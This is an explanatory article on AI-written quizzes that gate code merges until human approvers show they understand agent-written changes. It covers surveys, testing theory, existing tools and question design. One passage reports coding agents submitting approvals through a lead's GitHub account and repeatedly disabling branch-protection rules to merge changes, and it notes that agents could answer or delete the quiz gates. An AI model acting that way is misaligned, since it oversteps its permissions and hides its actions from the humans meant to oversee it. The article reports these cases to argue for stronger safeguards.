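# AI-generated quizzes as a check that human approvers understand what they approve

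## What an approval quiz is and how a test is judged

An approval quiz is a short test about one piece of work that the person responsible for approving the work must pass before the approval counts. An AI model usually writes the questions, and in most cases an AI model has also done the work. Software developers adopted the idea first, because AI models now write much of the code that people have to approve, but the same check could apply to a written argument or a mathematical proof.

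Suppose a coding agent (an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself) has just finished a task at a company that takes card payments. The agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that people review before it joins the shared codebase. The change makes the software automatically retry failed requests to the card processor. The diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, is 400 lines long. An engineer skims it and sees that the automated tests pass. When the engineer goes to click "approve", three questions appear.

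1. Which part of the system does this change affect: sign-up, payments or email?
2. How many times does the new code retry a failed request before it gives up?
3. The processor charges a card, but its reply never arrives. What does the new code do next?

The button stays locked until the engineer answers correctly. The engineer in this example is the approver, the human who signs off on a model's output. An approver may be a reviewer who had no part in the work, or the nominal author, who asked the agent for the change and submits it under their own name.

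### Four things a pass might mean

The quiz is meant to show that the approver understands the change. But "understands" is vague, and a pass could support any of four narrower conclusions.

The weakest conclusion is that the approver opened the work. Anyone who glanced at the diff knows it concerns payments, but so does anyone who read only the title. A somewhat stronger conclusion is that the approver remembers what the work contains, such as the limit on retries, though a person can remember the limit without knowing why it matters. A still stronger one is that the approver may be able to predict what the code will do in a situation the diff does not spell out, such as the lost reply. Finally, the approver might be able to find a fault in the work, if it has one.

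An engineer can correctly predict what code will do and still miss a fault in it. Suppose the agent's code gives every retry a new transaction number. The card processor then cannot recognise the second request as a repeat of the first, and the customer pays twice. An engineer who answers that the code "sends the charge request again" has predicted its behaviour correctly and earns full marks, perhaps without noticing that this behaviour is a fault. Finding the fault also requires knowing what the code should do, and that knowledge often lies outside the diff, for example in the card processor's rules.

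These abilities also don't strictly build on one another. A payments specialist might check the transaction number first, spot the double charge within a minute, and then get the retry limit wrong. If the company cares about faults, blocking the specialist is a false fail, and unlocking the button for the engineer who missed the double charge is a false pass. Asking about the fault directly doesn't easily fix this, because a question such as "could this code charge a customer twice?" reveals where to look.

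### Why people want such a check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited in August and September 2026. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 46% worried about having to answer for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited through social media posts, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them for suspiciously fast answers. Still, few people have a motive to exaggerate how often they approve code they do not fully understand.

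A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, supports the same conclusion. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported that only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most respondents (82%) said that developers still check most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% said that they understand the intent and not every detail, and another 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, paid for the survey and stands to gain from the impression that human reviewers are struggling. The 26% also excludes respondents who were only fairly confident, and being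 confident does not show that a respondent understands the code.

There is also behavioural evidence from a related kind of approval, the permission requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can show before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study in which one permission request, partway through each session, showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, and the testers were not working on their own code. People also tend to look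 at a command more quickly than at a code change. Users are more selective when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, and reject 39% of these plans.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined records from public software projects and found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, the review is often not independent. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person to examine the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

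A person does look at most agent-written changes in these projects, but an approval shows that somebody with authority performed an action, not what that person understood (Farrag and Saber, 2026, *Where Accountability Lives*). Farrag and Saber reviewed 121 items, including the documentation of four coding agents and 18 policy documents from seven providers. The providers' terms commonly make the user responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documented workflow that records whether the user did so. A quiz result is one possible way to fill that gap.

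Behind the worry about single approvals lies a worry about whole codebases. Comprehension debt is the growing gap between what a development team knows about its code and what it needs to understand in order to maintain and change that code. The definition is that of Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, who credits the term to Jason Gorman and separates it from technical debt, the accumulated cost of shortcuts in the code itself. Well-structured code that passes all its tests can still carry a great deal of comprehension debt, because the debt is a lack of knowledge in people. (A near relative, cognitive debt, means a team's loss of shared understanding in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), while other writers use it for the decline of an individual's own skills.)

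Ahmad read 621 diary entries by 207 students on a software project. One student described code that worked well at first but broke down when it needed changes, because the student struggled to understand even its simplest syntax. Ahmad also quotes a student who rewrote AI-generated code and made sure they understood it before using it. An approval quiz would make that habit a rule, but it tests only one person on one change. If the approver leaves the company the next month, the pass stays on record, but the team's debt is as large as if nobody had taken the quiz.

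### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

All of this assumes that a human ought to understand the change, which not everyone accepts. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues from existing studies, without a new experiment, that mandatory human review is now redundant for most changes. The four accepted goals of code review are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus holds that agents can serve each goal at lower cost, and that developers at large organisations now spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on a task that machines do without waiting or tiring. Older research gives some support, at least on defects. In one Microsoft study that Farrag and Saber cite, only about 15% of reviewers' comments were about possible defects.

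Monperrus especially criticizes having agents write code and requiring humans to review it. Errors in agent-written code tend to be hard to spot in plausible text, and careful review takes more effort than people will make, so reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes the tests. Every increase in writing speed also lengthens the review queue. Monperrus would have an independent agent review routine changes and involve a person only when agents report uncertainty or a change exceeds a set risk threshold.

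A related proposal is to treat code as disposable, so that nobody has to know it well. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents and a survey of 80 more. It describes an emerging practice that it calls regenerative software, in which the team keeps the specifications, tests and infrastructure and uses them to rebuild and revalidate the code whenever needed.

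Some companies have already moved in this direction. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of its own low-risk changes ship without human review. Anthropic's Claude Code team combines automated verification and AI review with human approval that depends on the risk of the change, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). Practice elsewhere can be looser than Monperrus would want. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote, and an agent checking its own work may miss the same problems it missed when writing it.

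Others hold that a responsible person must be able to explain a change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Osmani, an engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, asks how an on-call engineer can debug code at two in the morning if its author cannot say why it works. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, has reported that engineers at Anthropic must still understand every line an agent creates, "for now", so they can prevent unknown security holes and respond quickly to incidents. Open-source projects have tended towards a similar position. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises their policies as generally permitting AI assistance but requiring disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Many of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected tie understanding to ownership, and some say that review improves once a team refuses "the AI did it" as an excuse.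 These are opinions from blogs and forums, where nobody has measured the effect.

Monperrus answers the accountability objection by arguing that ethical scrutiny belongs in setting requirements and monitoring after release, and that humans should still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. It is not obvious who that person would be. LeadDev asked its respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it, and an automated system merges it. About 48% named the person who requested the change, and only 14% named the person who approved it. A company that quizzes its reviewers may therefore be quizzing people few of their colleagues would hold responsible.

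The two camps largely have different jobs in mind. Monperrus has the stronger argument about catching defects in routine changes before they merge, and it gets stronger as agents improve. Osmani is asking about what happens after the merge. The reply that an agent will also do the debugging at two in the morning is weakest when the agents themselves have misunderstood the system. Even Monperrus leaves the most serious approvals to people, and there is no assurance that people take more care over them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the questionnaire.

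An approval quiz is a different remedy for the rubber-stamping that Monperrus describes. It adds minutes to every approval, which lengthens the queue that Monperrus complains of. The extra time is worthwhile only if passing the quiz is real evidence that the approver understands what they are approving.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but it does not prescribe a quiz. These people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on its output, and override or stop it. Under an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties start to apply on December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for others. Farrag and Saber note that the Act does not list coding agents among high-risk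 systems, so most software teams' reasons for using a quiz are practical.

### Reliability and validity

Specialists in educational testing have spent decades studying what can be concluded from a test score, and their vocabulary applies to approval quizzes with little change. They call each question in a test an item. In a multiple-choice item, the stem is the question, the key is the answer that scores as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options. For the item about the lost reply, the key might be "it sends the charge request again". A good distractor would be one that a person might well believe after reading only the agent's summary, such as "it asks the processor whether the first charge went through".

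Reliability is how far a score would stay the same on another, equivalent set of questions. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment of the subject, divides the score that a person actually gets, X, into two parts:

X = T + E

Here T is the average score the person would get over a very large number of equivalent quizzes, and E is the error, which covers lucky guesses, lapses of attention and the accident of which questions came up. The theory treats T and E as uncorrelated, so the variance of X across a group of people is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from real differences between people:

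reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Reliability ranges from 0, where chance accounts for all the differences between scores, to 1, where it accounts for none. Three questions cover only a small part of a 400-line change, so an engineer who read only the retry loop might get three right on one set of questions and one right on the next.

High reliability is not enough, because a quiz can consistently measure the wrong thing. A long quiz on the names of the files in the diff might rank engineers in the same order every time, but it would measure their memory for file names. Validity also matters. It is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The psychologist Samuel Messick's chapter *Validity* (1989) is the classic statement of the view that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On that view, an engineer's score on the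 three questions about retries might be good evidence that the engineer opened the diff but poor evidence that the engineer would have caught the double charge.

Messick described two general threats to the interpretation of a test score. Both concern the "construct", the testing profession's word for the quality a test aims to measure, which here is understanding of the change. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of that quality. If the agent's change also alters a database and all three questions concern the retry loop, a pass doesn't show whether the approver understands the database change. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when factors unrelated to that quality raise or lower scores. Scores rise if the correct answer is always the longest option, or if the engineer pastes the questions into a chatbot. They fall if the wording is obscure, or if a competent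 approver reads slowly in the language of the quiz. Adding questions on untested parts of the change reduces underrepresentation, but it doesn't remove a giveaway that all the questions share.

### From an answer to a decision

Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this way of thinking into a procedure, which *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) sets out in full. Anyone who wants to rely on a test should write out every inference from a person's answers to the final decision, state what each inference assumes, and look for evidence on the assumptions that seem most doubtful. If any inference fails, the whole argument fails, however strong the other inferences are.

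For the payments quiz, the first step in the chain is *scoring*, which turns the engineer's answers into a mark. This is valid only if the answer key is correct. If the model that wrote the quiz misread the retry loop, an engineer who read it properly loses the point. The second step is *generalisation*, which goes from the mark on these three questions to the mark the engineer would have got on all the questions somebody could reasonably have asked about the change. Reliability is the main evidence for this step.

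Kane's third inference, *extrapolation*, goes from doing well on the questions to a claim about what the person can do outside the quiz. An approval quiz depends mostly on this step, and inspecting the questions cannot establish it. A team needs little evidence for this step if it takes a pass to mean that the approver opened the work, but if it takes a pass to mean that the approver would have noticed the double charge, it needs to know whether people who score well on such quizzes find more faults. Only an experiment that measures both quiz scores and faults found can show this.

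The chain ends with the *decision* to unlock the button or keep it locked. A claim about understanding doesn't settle that decision, since somebody must still choose a pass mark and weigh one kind of mistake against the other. On the payments change, a false pass could cost customers money, while a false fail means the engineer spends another ten minutes with the diff. On a correction to a help page, a false fail is the worse mistake, and it may be sensible to have no quiz. The decision also assumes something about what people do after failing. The locked button helps an engineer who goes back and reads the retry loop, but an engineer can get the same pass by trying other options until the button unlocks.

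## How quiz gates work in practice

Developers have released several tools that lock the merge button until somebody passes a quiz. Most run on GitHub, the website where many teams store and review code, and rely on two of its features. A GitHub Action is a script that runs automatically after an event in a codebase, such as someone opening a pull request. A required status check is a test that must report success before GitHub allows a merge. In a quiz gate, the script gets a quiz from an AI model and reports success for the required check only after a person answers correctly.

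### From the diff to the unlocked button

IslandBytes's *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a simple version called Commit Comprehension Gate. Suppose the company with the payment retries installs it. When the engineer opens the pull request, a script sends the diff to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which returns three multiple-choice questions and an answer key. The script posts the questions as a comment on the pull request, and a status check keeps the merge locked. The engineer replies with three answers. A second script confirms that the reply came from the account that opened the pull request, then compares the answers with the key without calling the model again. If all three match, the merge unlocks. Otherwise, the engineer can retry the same questions any number of times. New questions appear only when someone adds a commit (a saved set of changes)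 to the pull request.

dkamm's *PR Quiz*, which dates from July 2025, tests the reviewer instead. It starts when a reviewer approves a change. The script sends the change to an OpenAI model, opens a temporary web page with a multiple-choice quiz, and gives the reviewer ten minutes and three attempts. A team can choose another model, raise or remove the limit on attempts, and set the smallest change that triggers a quiz, which is 100 changed lines by default. Introducing the tool on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, dkamm, in *Show HN*, reported from limited testing that reasoning models wrote better questions but cost more. The model sees only the code changes and comments, so it cannot draw on the rest of the codebase or on design documents. For the payments change, it would have no access to the card processor's rules.

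A third tool, sphinx-ci, produces a quiz when somebody types "/sphinx" under a pull request. The team sets the number of questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts. sphinx-ci's *The Sphinx that makes you understand your own code* includes a sample question about the risk of a diff that adds a new entry point to a program without authentication. Like the question about charging a customer twice, this one usefully shows where to look, but an ordinary review comment would do that too.

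Some gates use written answers instead of multiple choice. *PR Guard* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a tool that posts three questions and sends the diff author's answers back to the model, which decides whether the author understands the diff. The author can't pick an option at random, but the model has to grade well in addition to writing good questions.

### Quizzes that people set themselves

Some developers quiz themselves voluntarily, with no lock to enforce it. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes a daily habit of having an agent write an illustrated explanation of each code change, with five questions at the end. Litt does not send code to colleagues before passing the quiz, and follows the same rule when reviewing theirs. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator", because an agent can easily work faster than a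 person can follow.

Litt uses the quiz mainly to understand the system, rather than to catch faults. Litt argues that agents are getting better at verifying their own work, but that people still need to understand a system to have good ideas about what to do with it next. Cheating on the quiz would therefore be pointless. However, in *Explain Diff*, Litt instructs the agent to put the explanation and the quiz on one page, so even an honest user can probably pass after reading only the explanation. Litt also reads the diff.

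Berdy (2026), in *I'm the new hire on a codebase I didn't write*, describes a similar habit and reports getting only three of the first ten quiz questions right. The questions were about how the main program behaves at Mergify, which makes software for managing merges. Berdy had joined the company a few months earlier and was changing that program almost every day, with Claude typing much of the code. One wrong answer concerned a "freeze", a period when the software blocks merges. The freeze in the question exempted pull requests labelled "hotfix" and "urgent". Berdy thought either label was enough, but the program requires both.

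Each of Berdy's questions comes from an assertion in Mergify's automated tests, a line stating the result the code must produce. After answering, Berdy sees the file and line number and can check the key. The model has still written a couple of supposedly wrong options that were also correct. Berdy's score of three out of ten is hard to interpret. Blind guessing among the four options would average 2.5, but the quiz picks rare cases as readily as common ones. The score suggests that Berdy could not yet predict what the program does in unusual situations, but it is weaker evidence about everyday behaviour. Berdy makes no larger claim and writes that "The design isn't validated".

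Examen, a free program that runs on the developer's own computer, also asks how sure the developer is. Each screen shows the code, the answer options and a confidence scale from 1 to 5, and the developer submits answer and confidence together. The example scores in its documentation fit this formula:

calibration quality = 1 − (c − r)²

The stated confidence, c, is rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, and r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An engineer who is certain that the retry code first queries the card processor about the lost charge, and is wrong, scores 0. A colleague who picks the same option but admits to having no idea scores 1. Examen reports accuracy separately because a person who claimed to have no idea on every question and got them all wrong would have a perfect score.

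An engineer who is confident in a wrong answer is a more dangerous approver than one who is unsure, because the unsure engineer may ask for help before approving. An ordinary pass mark doesn't distinguish between them. A quiz could also ask approvers how confident they are, but these ratings work best when they have no consequences. If a gate penalised confident mistakes, approvers could protect themselves by always claiming to be unsure.

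### Choices in the design

Quizzing the author has the advantage of happening before a colleague spends time on the change. It also tests the person whom about half of LeadDev's respondents would hold accountable. IslandBytes argues that whoever wrote the code should have to show they understand it, but in the cases that worry people most, an agent wrote it. Quizzing only the author does nothing about careless reviewers. A commenter on dkamm's announcement described a bug in code written by an employee the company had since laid off. Both reviewers still worked there, but neither could explain what the code did. Quizzing both the author and the reviewer, as Litt's rule requires, covers both cases but doubles the number of quizzes.

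Tools also differ in how hard they are to refuse. In nbbaier's *Quiz Gate*, a set of instructions for Claude, the agent offers a quiz before a merge, and the developer can decline. potatoman03's *code-comprehension-skill* blocks the commit, but its on-screen message includes instructions for skipping the quiz with a log entry or bypassing the check altogether. In *sphinx-ci*, Vielvoye presents the tool as "not a gate to pass" but a mirror, yet it unlocks the merge on GitHub after a sufficient score. It is hard for one quiz to be both a gate and a mirror, because people who have little reason to cheat when a result only informs them have a good reason once it unlocks a merge.

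A gate that blocks merges needs a rule for outages. According to sphinx-ci's *Support* page, the merge goes ahead if the service is down or Claude takes longer than 30 seconds. This means an outage doesn't delay urgent repairs, but it also lets dangerous changes through without a quiz. A payments company might prefer to keep the merge locked during an outage and let a named manager override the lock.

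Most of these tools let people look at the code while they answer. Examen puts it next to the question, and on GitHub the diff is one click away. This seems right for an approval, because reviewers can always look things up at work, and hiding the diff would mostly test memory. Berdy's quiz shows the source only after the person answers, which suits its aim of building lasting knowledge of a codebase. But when the code is visible, people can answer a question about the retry limit by searching for "retry", so the questions have to test more than the ability to find a line.

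Repeating the same questions after a failure keeps costs predictable but lets people pass by elimination. IslandBytes does this, calling the model only once for each version of the pull request. sphinx-ci generates new questions for each retry, which requires another model call and storing the diff, a copy of the company's code. Unlimited retries help when the model gets an answer wrong, a problem raised by a Hacker News reader. With Commit Comprehension Gate, a competent author can keep trying until the reply matches the mistaken key, whereas a reviewer using PR Quiz may run out of the three attempts allowed.

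Approvers should also be unable to read the answer key. IslandBytes stores it as hidden base64 text in the same comment as the questions, so that the gate needs no database. Base64 represents data as plain characters but doesn't keep it secret, so anyone who obtains the comment's source can decode the key in seconds. An agent that fetches the comments through GitHub's API also receives the hidden text. Encrypting the answer key with a password stored in the repository's settings would fix this without a database, though the team would have one more secret to manage. Users can also access the answer key on Litt's page or in Examen, but there they could deceive only themselves.

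### How approvers respond

None of these tools' makers has published evidence that a quiz gate reduces faults. They and their users have mostly described how people might get around one.

The mildest way to get around a quiz gate is to read only enough of the change to answer the questions. Commit Comprehension Gate posts its questions soon after the pull request opens, so an author can start with them and look up only the relevant lines. PR Quiz prevents this on the first attempt because the reviewer approves the change before seeing any questions. But the approval is then already on record when the quiz begins, and a reviewer who fails has to return to a change that seemed finished.

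Broader questions also help. nbbaier has the agent ask three to six questions, depending on the size of the change, starting with any departures from the plan that it noted. The user did not make these decisions and may not know about them. The method adds a few minutes to large changes and depends on the agent having recorded its departures.

An approver can also paste the questions into another AI model. Several readers of dkamm's announcement raised this first, and one predicted that a rival tool for answering the quizzes would appear within a week. Examen's documentation acknowledges that copying a question into another model defeats the tool. Mohammad similarly replies that PR Guard depends heavily on developer culture. PR Quiz's time limit does little to prevent this, because a chatbot answers within seconds. dkamm added the limit only to stop the script from running indefinitely.

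IslandBytes also claims that its identity check prevents teammates from answering for the author and automated bots from satisfying the gate. The claim about bots holds only if no agent can use the author's account. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests at a London financial software startup where Manji is the technical lead and agents worked through people's GitHub accounts. Between September 28 and October 16, 2026, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests, excluding those from an automated updating tool, and an agent submitted every approval. Some approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others rested on the agent's own judgement. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub showed them all as ordinary approvals by the lead. An agent with the same access could answer a quiz, and the gate would record that the author had passed.

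Such an agent may also be able to disable the quiz gate. At Manji's company, agents several times switched off the rules that protect the main branch, merged a change, and switched the rules back on. A Hacker News reader had already pointed out that a pull request could delete the quiz script. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, reserving approval credentials for people, and letting only people change the protection rules. This takes time to set up, and people then have to submit their approvals themselves. These measures make it much harder for an agent to take the quiz without being asked, but a person can still copy the questions into a chatbot.

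A conversation is harder to fake than a quiz, because a colleague who asks the engineer why each retry has a new transaction number can follow up on a vague answer at once. nbbaier's rule is that nobody should merge a change they "can't defend live". But the conversation takes up two people's time, and these teams are short of reviewers' time.

Even honest approvers may tire of quizzes. IslandBytes puts the usual cost of running the model at 5 to 10 cents per pull request, and sphinx-ci puts it at about one cent per quiz. Reviewers' time costs far more. At Manji's company, engineers gave a median of 6.5 approvals a day on days when they approved anything, and Berdy needs about two minutes for one question. At those rates, three questions per approval would take a reviewer nearly 40 minutes a day, while running the model would cost less than a dollar.

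New commits add to the burden. In the same weeks at Manji's company, a quarter of pull requests (84 of 332) lost an approval after someone changed them. In 29 of the 106 lost approvals, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with the main codebase. One engineer said that approving again after such an update, with the diff unchanged, takes "close to zero" effort. A gate that writes fresh questions after every commit would require another quiz for each of these updates. Comparing the old and new diffs first would avoid most of these repeat quizzes with almost no extra work.

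*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people deliberate when they might otherwise rely on a quick impression, can lose their effect. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, such steps changed behaviour, but they made the system less pleasant to use and did not affect everyone equally. Even if a step improves the average result in an experiment, experienced reviewers may still learn to type meaningless text to get past it. This risk is worth taking seriously because Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands the more permission requests they had seen.

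The usual countermeasure is to exempt small changes. PR Quiz's default minimum is 100 changed lines. nbbaier skips changes of under about 20 lines, along with typo fixes and routine updates, because a quiz on trivia "erodes the habit". But size is a poor guide to danger. Another of sphinx-ci's sample questions is about lowering the maximum number of retries from three to zero, a change that could fit on one line and fall below both thresholds. Requiring a quiz for certain subjects, such as payments or passwords, would suit such cases better, though somebody has to maintain the list of subjects.

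A team could also look at how people approve changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists warning signs such as repeatedly accepting one agent's work and approving a change very soon after seeing it. The team should use these signs to decide where to try an extra step, not as proof that a reviewer was careless. A company has to monitor its reviewers to use these signs, and it may lose some of their goodwill. dkamm remarked that companies would love to track reviewers' quiz scores.

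### What reviewers already ask for

Many reviewers check for understanding without a quiz. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code-review experience in 31 countries about pull requests that AI had largely written. Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Before reviewing AI-written code that a newcomer seemed to have submitted in passing, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to demonstrate understanding of it.

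Respondents chose these answers from a list, which may have suggested some of the ideas to them. But in response to an open question about how their communication had changed, 56 of the 195 who gave a substantive answer also mentioned human ownership or accountability. One respondent does not consider a mostly AI-generated pull request ready for review if "no human can explain or maintain it".

Rahman and colleagues argue that AI has made some of the older signs of effort easy to produce. A fluent description or a statement of ownership no longer shows that its author understands the change, because a model can write either one. How a newcomer acts during the review counts for more. Among respondents, 82.4% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential, and 81.2% said the same of testing evidence beyond "it works for me".

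A quiz could spare reviewers some of this questioning by testing the author first, but it would not obviously replace the rest. When Rahman and colleagues asked for one change to team guidelines, the proposals fell into six groups, led by rules on when AI-written code is acceptable and what evidence must accompany it. None of the groups concerned testing comprehension. Passing a quiz also doesn't commit the author to maintaining the code, and more respondents asked about that commitment than about a statement of ownership.

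## Writing questions that require understanding of the code

Most of the tools described so far leave the choice of questions to a model, which can easily produce a quiz that tests very little. A short piece of code is enough to show the difference between a weak question and a strong one. Suppose this Python function is the core of the change that retries payments:

```
 1  def charge_with_retry(processor, order, max_retries=3):
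 2      attempts = 0
 3      while attempts <= max_retries:
 4          request_id = new_id()
 5          try:
 6              return processor.charge(order.card, order.total, request_id)
 7          except Timeout:
 8              attempts += 1
 9              wait(2 ** attempts)
10      order.status = "unpaid"
11      return None
```

On each pass through the loop (lines 3 to 9), the function creates a transaction number and asks the card processor to charge the card. If the processor replies, line 6 returns the reply and the function ends. If no reply arrives in time, a `Timeout` error occurs, and the function adds one to its count of attempts, pauses and tries again. The pauses last 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Once the count exceeds the limit, the function marks the order as unpaid.

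Suppose also that the agent's summary of the change says payments now retry up to three times, with a longer wait after each failure, so that a brief network problem no longer loses a sale.

### Six kinds of question

| Kind | Weak item | Strong item | Key to the strong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of names | Which function does the change add: `charge_with_retry`, `send_invoice` or `reset_password`? | Which error makes the function try again: `Timeout`, `ConnectionLost` or `ServerBusy`? | `Timeout` |
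| Recognition of a snippet | Which comes from the change: a retry loop, or some lines that send an email? | Which comes from the change: `while attempts <= max_retries:` or `for attempt in range(max_retries + 1):`? | The first |
| Purpose | What is the function for? | What does `return` on line 6 achieve? | It ends the loop once the processor replies |
| Tracing | How many times does the function retry if the processor never replies? | If the processor never replies, how many requests does the function send, and how long does it pause in total? | Four requests, 30 seconds |
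| Effect of a change | What would happen if `max_retries` were 5? | What would happen if somebody deleted line 8 and the processor never replied? | The function would send requests for ever, with one-second pauses |
| Finding a fault | Could this code charge a customer twice? | When would this function do something the company doesn't want, and which line is responsible? | After a lost reply it may charge again, because of line 4 |

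Someone who had read only the summary could answer every weak item. Only one of the function names contains the word "retry", and only one of the snippets relates to payments. The summary states the function's purpose and the number of retries, and anyone can work out the effect of a limit of five by swapping one number for another. The weak fault item includes its own answer.

The strong recall item is harder because all three error names fit a "brief network problem". A correct answer still shows only that the approver has seen line 7, and an approver with the code on the screen can find it in seconds. The strong recognition item makes sense only if the code is hidden. Both of its options make the loop run the same number of times, so an approver who understands the loop may not remember which one the agent used, and blocking them would be a false fail.

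The approver can't answer the next three strong items by searching for a word. For the purpose item, they have to see that a reply stops further charges. For the tracing item, they have to notice that `<=` allows one original request plus three retries, and that the function pauses even after the last failure, when no retry follows. The item about deleting line 8 requires knowing that the count controls both when the loop ends and how long each pause lasts.

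An open question about unwanted behaviour doesn't reveal where to look, but it is hard to score. The expected answer is the new transaction number on line 4, but an approver could reasonably object to the useless 16-second pause, or to line 10, which marks an order as unpaid even though the processor may have charged the card. The question generator can also only include a fault in the answer key if it has found it, and it should simply report any fault it finds. It could instead plant an error in a copy of the function and ask for the faulty line. The original would have to be hidden, or the approver could find the error by comparing the two versions.

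### Questions about learners' code

Programming teachers faced a similar problem before AI models could write working code. A student can get a program to work by trial and error, or by copying, without understanding it. In *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically*, Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva (2021) proposed automatically generating "questions about learners' code" from a student's own program for that student to answer.

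The method generates questions from templates and needs no language model. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, lists facts such as variable names and where each loop begins and ends. A second program runs the code on test inputs and records what happens, such as the values a variable takes. Each template has a list of what a program must contain for the template to apply, and the system fills in the blanks in those that fit.

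For the payment function, a template about where a loop ends would produce the question "What is the last line inside the loop that starts on line 3?" The static analyser supplies the key, 9. A template about a variable's values requires running the code. If the function ran with a stand-in for the card processor that never replies, the computer would record `attempts` taking the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that sequence would be the key. Such a key records what the code did, so it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the code. Many pull requests already include automated tests that could supply the inputs for these runs, much as Berdy's quiz takes its keys from the assertions in Mergify's tests.

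Lehtinen and colleagues chose what to ask about using the Block Model, a scheme by the education researcher Carsten Schulte. It separates knowledge of a program's text, execution and purpose, at scales from a single element to the whole program. In the payment example, recall and recognition concern the text, while tracing and predicting the effect of a change concern execution. Finding a fault can involve more than one category, because it often means noticing that the program's execution doesn't serve its purpose.

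Several studies have since found that people who write working programs often answer such questions incorrectly. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, wrote questions by hand for an online beginners' course, and the students answered in their own words. About a third of the 82 students who answered the first set got at least one of its three questions wrong. Nearly all (95%) could name their function's two parameters (its inputs), but 33% could not say where their values came from.

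Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, automatically generated multiple-choice questions for 291 engineering students on a second programming course. Each student had written a short program to calculate average rainfall, and all but 13 of the programs passed every test. Even so, 79 students (27%) got at least one of their two or three deliberately simple questions wrong. The success rate was 86% for picking out the variable names, 85% for identifying which line could send the program to its error-handling code, and 96% for identifying the purpose of a line.

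These results also give some evidence about which kinds of question are worth asking. Students who failed the question about variable names did about as well on the rest of the course as those who passed it. Those who failed the error-handling question finished with a median of about 4,230 course points, compared with 5,370 for those who got it right. The gap was larger for the purpose question, though only ten students failed it. This suggests that a question about names may test little beyond knowledge of names, although course points don't measure how well students catch faults.

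Questions about execution also tend to be harder than questions about text. The clearest example reviewed in *Chatbot-Based Assessment of Code Understanding in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Cikalleshi and Breu, 2026) is Jask, a tool that generates questions about students' Java programs. Students correctly answered more than 80% of its questions about structure but fewer than half of those about execution. Questions from the same template could also be much harder for one program than for another, so a fixed set of templates doesn't guarantee quizzes of equal difficulty.

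Authors fail for several reasons. Some copied the code or kept adjusting it until the tests passed, and others followed a teaching assistant's directions. Some failures have little to do with understanding, since a student may be careless or may not know that programmers call `print` a function and not a variable. Lehtinen and colleagues did not interview the rainfall students, so they could not tell how common each reason was. Both courses took place before ChatGPT existed, and at least most of these students had typed their own programs. The nominal author of an agent's pull request may not have done even that, though a professional engineer is much less likely to be confused by terminology.

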